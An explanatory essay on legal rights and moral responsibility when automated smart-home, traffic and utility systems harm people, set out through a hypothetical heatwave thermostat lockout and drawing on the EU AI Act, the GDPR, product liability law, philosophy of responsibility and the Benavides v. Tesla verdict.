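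Many lockouts may not involve AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it doesn't cover a simple rule that an engineer wrote, such as "set every thermostat to 26 °C in an emergency". A household locked out by such a rule has fewer rights than one locked out by an AI system, even if the room gets just as hot.

### A stop button for the operator

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee while the systems are running. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

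This amounts to a legal requirement for an override and a fallback state. The override belongs to the operator's staff, such as the city's traffic engineers, rather than to the pedestrian, which is sensible at a busy junction. Article 14 doesn't require an engineer to listen to her, but it may help her indirectly, because an engineer who agrees that 90 seconds is too long cannot claim that the software is impossible to overrule.

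The amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that installs adaptive signals in the summer of 2027 could therefore run them for three years before Article 14 applies.

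### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on a high-risk system's output. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated.

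However, the European Commission's *Article 86* exempts the systems in point 2 of Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists these as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The traffic signal is high-risk but exempt, and so would a utility's software be if it counted as a safety component of the grid. The front door is not high-risk, so the article does not cover it. Article 86 therefore helps with none of the woman's three complaints.

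Article 86 could help someone whom guards banned from a shopping centre after its cameras picked their face out of a crowd. Even then, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the article matters only to the extent that the GDPR does not already provide an explanation.

The timing is also open to dispute. The amendments kept Article 86's original start date of 2 August 2026, which Austria's social affairs ministry had given consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025). But they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. An organisation could argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027, and a person could answer that Annex III already lists the high-risk systems.

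Steptoe also describes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain, without showing that a decision affected them. Once Article 14 applies, a pedestrian could report signals that staff cannot stop. But a complaint about a long wait will fail if the signals comply with the Act.

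### Data from the thermostat

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A user is anyone who owns, rents or otherwise has a contractual right to use the product. Users can get the data for free and have it sent to most companies they choose. The household with the locked thermostat could ask for the thermostat's temperature record and give it to a consumer group. A record showing that the living room reached 31 °C during the lockout would be good evidence for a complaint.

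But the Data Act does not require the company to let her control the thermostat or to explain why it locked the dial. Her right to the data also generally excludes conclusions the company has drawn from it, such as a prediction of how long she will tolerate the heat. The tenant may count as a user of the front door's entry system if her lease gives her the use of it, but a visitor does not. The city owns the traffic signal, so any right to its data belongs to the city.

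An older law, the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, may be more useful against the lock. It lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. A European utility that reserved the right to change its scheme's rules at any time, as Xcel did in Minnesota, might be unable to enforce that term.

### A patchwork in the United States

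The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. A customer's constitutional rights against an electricity company depend partly on who owns it. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a couple thought a city-owned utility was billing them twice. The US Supreme Court held that the utility could not cut them off without telling them how to dispute the bill and letting them put their case to an employee who could correct a mistake. But in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court had held that a private utility did not owe its customers constitutional due process, even though the state regulated it closely.

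Seattle's city-owned utility is therefore in a different position from Xcel, a private company. Neither case settles the question of lockouts, since a few hours at 26 °C is much less serious than losing power.

Xcel's customers can complain to the state commission that regulates private utilities' rates and terms of service. A commission can order changes to a scheme's rules as well as settle one household's dispute, so in this respect an American customer may have a better way to contest the lock than Article 22 offers. A company that promises people can opt out of any event and then locks their thermostats may also have broken consumer law on deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission can act on this, but individuals who want to sue usually have to rely on state law.

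Someone locked out by an entry system has to rely on tenancy law and local rules, such as New York City's limits on entry data. California has also adopted rules that give people rights over automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and loans, with compliance required from January 2027. These rules fit the case of a landlord's software rejecting a rental application much better than that of a scanner failing to recognise an existing tenant.

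A 2024 White House memorandum, cited in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), required federal agencies to offer human consideration and remedies for certain harmful decisions involving AI. Its 2025 replacement still calls for remedies or appeals. Neither memorandum applies to private utilities, landlords or city traffic departments.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should draw on its tradition of due process to create an individual right to contest AI decisions. They distinguish precise rules from open-ended standards, and rights to a procedure from rights to a particular result. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but leaves most of the procedure open. US law on credit card bills is much more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must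 resolve it within two billing cycles, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

A similar rule for thermostats could give a customer 60 days to dispute a lockout and require the utility to pay compensation unless it proved there had been an emergency. The customer would not need a lawyer to interpret "similarly significantly". But a precise rule covers only the problems its drafters anticipated, and this one would not help someone whose home was too hot during an emergency.

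### One decision at a time

A serious weakness of these rights is that most of them require a decision about a particular person, whereas environments act continuously and on groups. Suppose a new signal programme adds 30 seconds to each wait at a crossing that 5,000 people use every day. Together they lose almost 42 hours a day, but no court would call a 30-second delay a significant decision about any one of them. If most of them are old, the programme may also be unfair to them as a group.

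Discrimination law can help a person who objects to a permanent arrangement that puts a whole group at a disadvantage. In a mostly Roma district of one Bulgarian town, the electricity company CHEZ put the meters on pylons six to seven metres high, while elsewhere they were at about head height. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read hers. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered alongside the Roma residents, and that the practice could be unlawful even if the company was trying to prevent tampering.

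Blind pedestrians in New York City won a similar case about traffic signals. In 2020, a federal judge found that the city had broken disability law because more than 95% of its junctions with signals had no sounds or vibrations to tell blind people when to cross. A later order required the city to add these at thousands of junctions over ten years. The pedestrians did not have to identify a decision about any of them individually. But these laws protect people only on grounds such as ethnicity and disability, so they don't help when all pedestrians are kept waiting equally.

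Parts of the GDPR can also apply to continuous systems. Under Article 21, a person can object at any time to some uses of her data, and the organisation must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 35 requires an assessment before any large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area, and organisations should seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. These rules suit cameras much better than Article 22 does, but they still apply only when a system processes personal data.

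People do not always have to act alone. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act from 27 July 2026, a date the European Union brought forward. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents about AI systems, which could reveal a pattern that no pedestrian could see. However, they can get only documents that the Act requires someone to keep, and most duties to keep them have not started for high-risk systems.

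Kaminski and Urban want individuals to be able to challenge decisions, in addition to oversight of whole systems. This seems right, because an official who studies average waiting times may never learn that a man in a wheelchair can't cross before the light changes unless he complains.

Abiri suggests that when it is impractical to explain every decision, organisations should publish stable principles for the whole system and offer impartial reviews that can correct both outcomes and rules. At the crossing, the city could publish the longest wait it allows and promise to review the timing whenever residents show that they have waited longer. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a city to do this, so the woman would have to persuade her council.

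## Who is responsible for what a smart environment does?

Most of the rights described so far are for people who want an explanation or a different decision. Someone who has already been hurt will also want to know who should be held responsible.

Suppose a frail 82-year-old woman rents a top-floor flat. On a hot August afternoon, her electricity company calls an emergency event, as Xcel did in Colorado. From two until six, her thermostat can't be adjusted and lets the air conditioner run only half the time. The air conditioner is also old and weak. It could have held the flat at 29 °C by running constantly, and a sound one could have held it at 28 °C by running half the time. Because hers is weak and runs only half the time, the flat reaches 33 °C. At three she tries the dial, reads that an energy emergency has locked it, and lies down. A neighbour finds her at seven, confused and badly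 dehydrated, and she spends two weeks in hospital.

The thermostat did have an override. Holding down two buttons for ten seconds would have unlocked it, and the instructions were on page 14 of a booklet in her kitchen drawer.

At least seven parties played some part:

| Party | Its part in the harm | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat maker | Built a lock with no temperature limit | The thermostat had an override |
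| Software supplier | Wrote a program that learned to pick flats with large savings and few overrides | Nobody told it to pick frail people |
| Utility | Called the event and set its length | It was preventing a blackout |
| Installer | Left the booklet without showing her the buttons | Nobody paid for a demonstration |
| Landlord | Enrolled the building, kept the payments and put off replacing the air conditioner | He did not know about that day's event |
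| Tenant | Did not unlock the thermostat or phone for help | She did not know how to unlock it, and the heat confused her |
| Regulator | Approved the scheme without asking about vulnerable residents | The scheme complied with the law |

### How blame thins out

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she helped cause it, had some control over it, and knew or should have known what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that philosophers have usually described people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. A man who punches his neighbour meets all three conditions himself, but in the flat they are spread across seven parties.

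The landlord knew that the tenant was frail and her air conditioner weak, but not that the utility would lock her thermostat. The utility knew which flats had locked thermostats, but not who lived in them. The thermostat measured 33 °C and sent the reading to the utility's server, where nobody looked at it. But ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. The utility's excuse is poor, because a company that collects room temperatures during a heatwave can easily set an alarm for dangerous ones.

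Control was just as divided. The engineer on duty could cancel the event for all 20,000 homes but not for a single home. The landlord could have bought a new air conditioner in spring but could not unlock the thermostat in August. Only the tenant could have unlocked it that afternoon, and she didn't know how.

The landlord and the utility can each truthfully say that the flat would have stayed below 30 °C if the other had acted differently. If that were an excuse, both would escape blame. It makes more sense to count both as causes, because a change by either would have prevented the harm. The regulator's contribution is harder to assess, because its approval made an injury slightly more likely in thousands of homes without determining what happened in any of them.

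In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them to account. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that several programmers and executives had helped to produce. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again.

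When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find someone to blame for two reasons. Somebody may have been seriously careless, but outsiders can't tell who, in which case good records would help. Or everyone may have been only slightly careless, in which case even perfect records would not reveal anyone who deserves blame in proportion to two weeks in hospital.

### A program that nobody could predict

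The problem of many hands can arise with a very simple machine. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn create a further problem.

With ordinary machines, the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, that is his responsibility. If the candle explodes, it is the maker's. The manual gives the operator control by telling him what the machine will do. (Candles don't need one, because everyone knows how they work.)

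A machine that keeps learning after delivery may do things that no manual could describe. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in a smart building learn traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. One lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable however good the programmer is. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anybody, and calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society will have to face the gap because giving up such machines is unrealistic.

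The software supplier could offer the same defence, because no programmer chose her flat. Its program learned on its own to pick flats whose occupants almost never unlock their thermostats.

This defence is weak. Anyone could have predicted that a program that restricts cooling in heatwaves would sometimes choose a flat where somebody was ill, even if nobody could have predicted that it would choose this one. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point, although it is the main one in the tenant's case. The supplier could also have limited the program without being able to predict what it would do, by adding an ordinary rule, written by a person, that lifted the restriction in any flat that reached 30 °C.

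Some philosophers therefore deny that there is a new gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with these machines. According to another version of this view, a machine has no right to act on its own, so whoever puts it to work accepts responsibility for it in advance.

These replies are convincing when the danger was foreseeable. Sometimes it was not, but that can happen even when the machine does not learn. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. He also makes the more worrying claim that such cases will become common, but he supports it with examples rather than a count.

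Even if nobody deserves blame, someone may owe the tenant an explanation, and someone should have the job of preventing a repeat next summer.

### The nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

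In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the pilots' training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus knew about the icing problem before the crash and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

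Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. By the same reasoning, the thermostat worked correctly because it locked when it should have and had a working override, so only the tenant can have failed.

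When an automated system harms someone, people may blame the machine or the person nearest to it. Newspapers blamed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, for overdosing patients. The technicians had no sign of the overdoses except patients' reports of pain, and months of inquiries had taken place before the story became public. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators then found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may have been watching a video at the time, so the driver still bears some blame despite Uber's failings.

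Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. But they suggest that it is most likely when news spreads quickly and someone nearby seems to have been able to prevent the harm. An override button can make it seem that the occupant could have prevented it.

### The button she did not press

A person deserves blame for not using an override only if she knew about it, understood the danger and could act. Suppose a healthy man of thirty has practised unlocking his thermostat, but stays in a room at 33 °C to prove a point to his landlord. If he faints, he is largely to blame. The tenant, however, didn't know about the two buttons. Overheating can also cause confusion, so this override relied on her judgement when the heat could impair it.

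The utility has no good reason to be surprised either, because households in the Canadian experiment rarely used their override. Anyone who designs an override for emergencies should expect many people not to use it.

The tenant might have received less blame without an override on the thermostat, because people would have asked why the utility gave her no way to cool her flat. Because the buttons exist, a spokesman can say that customers are always in control. The override is still worth having because it helps people who know about it, but it shouldn't be the only protection. If the thermostat had unlocked itself at 30 °C and alerted the utility, her safety would not have depended on whether she had read page 14.

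### Meaningful human control

Another response to the responsibility gap is to design systems so that it doesn't arise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what this would require. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep such control but nobody had defined it in detail. Having a human present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is not really in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will.

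A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. One test is whether it would act differently if those facts were different. For example, a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from huskies appeared to make no mistakes, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The program that chose the tenant's flat has a similar fault. It treats a lack of overrides as a sign of comfort, so it would have locked her thermostat whether she was away on holiday or ill in bed.

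The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or runs the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace his responsibility back to the decision to drink.

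Responsibility for the August lockout might similarly go back to a meeting in March. Suppose the utility's manager knows how long events last but has never asked how the program picks flats, and the supplier's engineer knows how it picks them but thinks of the result as a list of meter numbers. If nobody is in a position to understand both, the system does not meet the tracing condition and the utility should not be using it.

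Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should find out before a flight whether he can override the collision-avoidance system. Designers, in turn, have a duty not to make this check too difficult. If a user could not have discovered the problem, responsibility may lie with the people who built the system. The tenant could hardly have tested an emergency lock before an emergency, so the maker and installer should have made sure she knew about the override.

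The main weakness of this account is that it doesn't specify whose reasons the system has to track. They may be the designers' or lawmakers' reasons instead of the user's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. A utility could therefore meet both conditions while leaving its customers no control.

### Everyone is responsible by default

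Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, discusses harms that result from a combination of actions that are not wrong in themselves. He proposes finding everyone who contributed to the harm and treating each of them as fully responsible by default, even if nobody intended it. People can avoid responsibility by showing they were not involved. The group then changes what it does and repeats the process until the outcome is acceptable.

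The idea draws partly on strict liability, under which people can be legally liable without being at fault. It also borrows from how neural networks are trained, in which a program sends information about an error back through the connections that produced it and adjusts them.

Floridi illustrates the approach with two Dutch cases. No more than two cyclists may ride side by side. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. On one river, no more than three boats could moor side by side. In 1931, the court held only the fourth boat responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to correct the situation.

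It matters that each of the seven parties is responsible for the whole harm, because if each carried only a seventh of the responsibility, they might all leave the problem to somebody else. Full responsibility gives each of them a good reason to ask in March what will happen to frail tenants in a heatwave. This can work only if they all know the rule beforehand, as Floridi says they should. He wants to prevent harm more than to punish people.

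However, the tenant also helped to cause the outcome, so by default she is as responsible for her injury as the utility is. Floridi allows responsibility to be adjusted according to how easily each party could have avoided the harm. As with the first three boats, this would remove most or all of the tenant's responsibility, but people would again have to argue about who controlled what.

Floridi acknowledges that his approach could make some people too cautious while others remain reckless. For example, a careful installer might refuse to work on the scheme, leaving the jobs to someone who never reads the rules.

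### When surroundings change the person

A smart environment can also affect whether someone can fairly be blamed for what they do. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) use a standard set of conditions for being a moral agent. A person must be able to choose freely and think about what she ought to do, and she must be motivated and able to act on her conclusions. They imagine six people whose AI devices add or remove one of these abilities.

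One of them, Riku, wants to be considerate but cannot recognise other people's emotions, so he often upsets them without noticing. He starts wearing a helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices. Other people can now fairly blame him for ignoring their distress, when blaming him would have been unfair before. A device that gives someone a new ability can therefore also give them new responsibilities.

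Suppose a man with a poor memory has a speaker at home that tells him when he has left the cooker on. If he hears the warning, ignores it and starts a fire, he deserves more blame than if he had forgotten. But if a faulty update has silenced the warning, the company that released the update is partly responsible.

Another of the six, Reko, lets an assistant plan his days until he no longer feels in charge of his decisions. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to judge him as before, but say this depends on whether he chose the device knowing the risks. The woman in the hot flat never opted in, because her landlord enrolled the building.

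Telakivi and colleagues suggest treating Riku's helmet as part of him, but Reko's assistant as something outside him that suppresses his agency. They argue that whatever gives someone the abilities needed for moral agency is part of that agent. This is rather convenient, because it puts the boundary between person and device wherever that produces the intuitive answer. The boundary may also be unnecessary, since we can reach the same conclusions by asking what each man could understand and do.

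Operators' surroundings also matter. Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd argue in *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2024) that people stay sensitive to moral reasons partly because others react to what they do. They studied street gangs and online communities of "incels", who resent women for not having sex with them. They conclude that gangs distort their members' moral sense more, because they take over more of a person's life and are harder to leave.

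A utility's control room can keep staff from seeing how their actions affect people. An engineer sees demand falling on a screen but never meets anyone in a hot flat. The utility could display the highest room temperatures next to the demand figures, or have engineers phone a few households each time they reduce demand. If managers do neither, they share the blame for their staff's indifference.

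### Claiming compensation in the European Union

The tenant needs money for her care whether or not anyone deserves blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which do not mention software.

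Suppose the flat is in an EU country and the thermostat went on sale in 2027. Under the new directive, software is itself a product, even if it runs in the cloud. A connected service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. The system that locks thermostats looks similar, so the utility might be liable as the maker of a defective component. It could reply that it only decided how to run the grid.

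Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control, or by their failure to provide updates needed for safety. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The supplier therefore can't avoid liability just because the program learned on its own to pick flats where nobody used the override.

The tenant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Since the thermostat did what its designers intended, her lawyer would have to argue that a cooling lock without a temperature limit is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, once her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the temperature logs and the data used to select flats. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. If the technology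 makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

The directive also reduces the problem of many hands. If several companies are liable, the tenant can claim the full amount from any of them and let them divide the cost. They cannot reduce her compensation on the grounds that the landlord's weak air conditioner contributed to the harm. But a court can reduce it if she was partly at fault, so the companies might still bring up the two buttons.

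The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. It does not cover discomfort, so neighbours who were merely hot would receive nothing. Claims against the landlord, installer or regulator would depend mostly on national law.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness had affected what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act doesn't replace the directive, because it regulates AI systems but does not provide compensation for the people they injure.

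### A jury divides the fault

An American jury recently had to divide responsibility between the maker of an automated system and its user. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he reached for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was seriously injured.

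Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court did not accept this as a reason to end the case, because a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the trial was partly about whether drivers could use Autopilot in unsafe conditions, whether it monitored their attention well enough, and whether Tesla's marketing had exaggerated what the system could safely do.

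In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. CarComplaints reported Tesla's total as $242.57 million, which is almost twice the victims' losses.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. They argued that excessive punitive damages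 discourage useful innovation.

The jury had no formula for dividing the blame 67 to 33, and another jury might have chosen different figures. An earlier jury assigned Tesla no blame for a fatal crash linked to Autopilot in which the driver had been drinking. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders, which may have made jurors more willing to consider causes other than the driver's mistake.

McGee had real control of the car and chose to look away from the road, so he was not simply a moral crumple zone. Despite his carelessness, the Florida jury assigned a third of the fault to the manufacturer. That verdict would not bind a European court, but the tenant had much less control over her thermostat than McGee had over his car, so it would be hard to justify assigning her anything close to his 67%.

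### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts give different answers about the hot flat:

| Account | Who is responsible for the injury? | What about the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody for the program's choice of flat, though the landlord may be for the air conditioner | Not responsible |
| No new gap | Those who used the program without a safe limit | Not responsible |
| Meaningful human control | Those who designed or ran a system that nobody fully understood | Responsible only if she could have checked the lock beforehand |
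| Shared by default | All seven parties, with adjustments for how easily each could have prevented it | Responsible at first, then probably not |
| EU product liability | The maker, and possibly the supplier and the utility | Any fault of hers may reduce her compensation |
| Percentages of fault | Each party the court finds at fault, according to its share | Her share depends on what she knew and could do |

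They disagree most about the software supplier. Matthias would excuse the supplier because it could not predict which flat the program would choose. The directive makes that excuse largely useless. Those who deny the gap would say that the supplier only had to foresee the type of harm. Their view fits this case better, because heat is an obvious danger when a program restricts air conditioning. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the same program had caused a harm that nobody had reason to expect.

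Most of these accounts don't hold the regulator responsible, because it made no product and didn't choose the flat or call the event. Floridi includes it because it contributed to the outcome. That seems right, since with one decision it could have required a temperature limit in every home. It would be unfair to blame its staff as much as a manager who ignored a reading of 33 °C, but they should have to explain why they approved the scheme, and to change the rules before the next summer.

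The accounts that excuse the tenant do so for different reasons, which would matter if she had known about the buttons. Suppose the installer had shown her how to use them, and she had remembered but decided to wait until six. Floridi could then hold her partly responsible, and a court could reduce her compensation. But the temperature reading would still have been on the utility's server, and the lock would still have had no limit. Her mistake would add a cause without removing the others, so it would be a reason to give her some of the responsibility, but not to excuse the companies.
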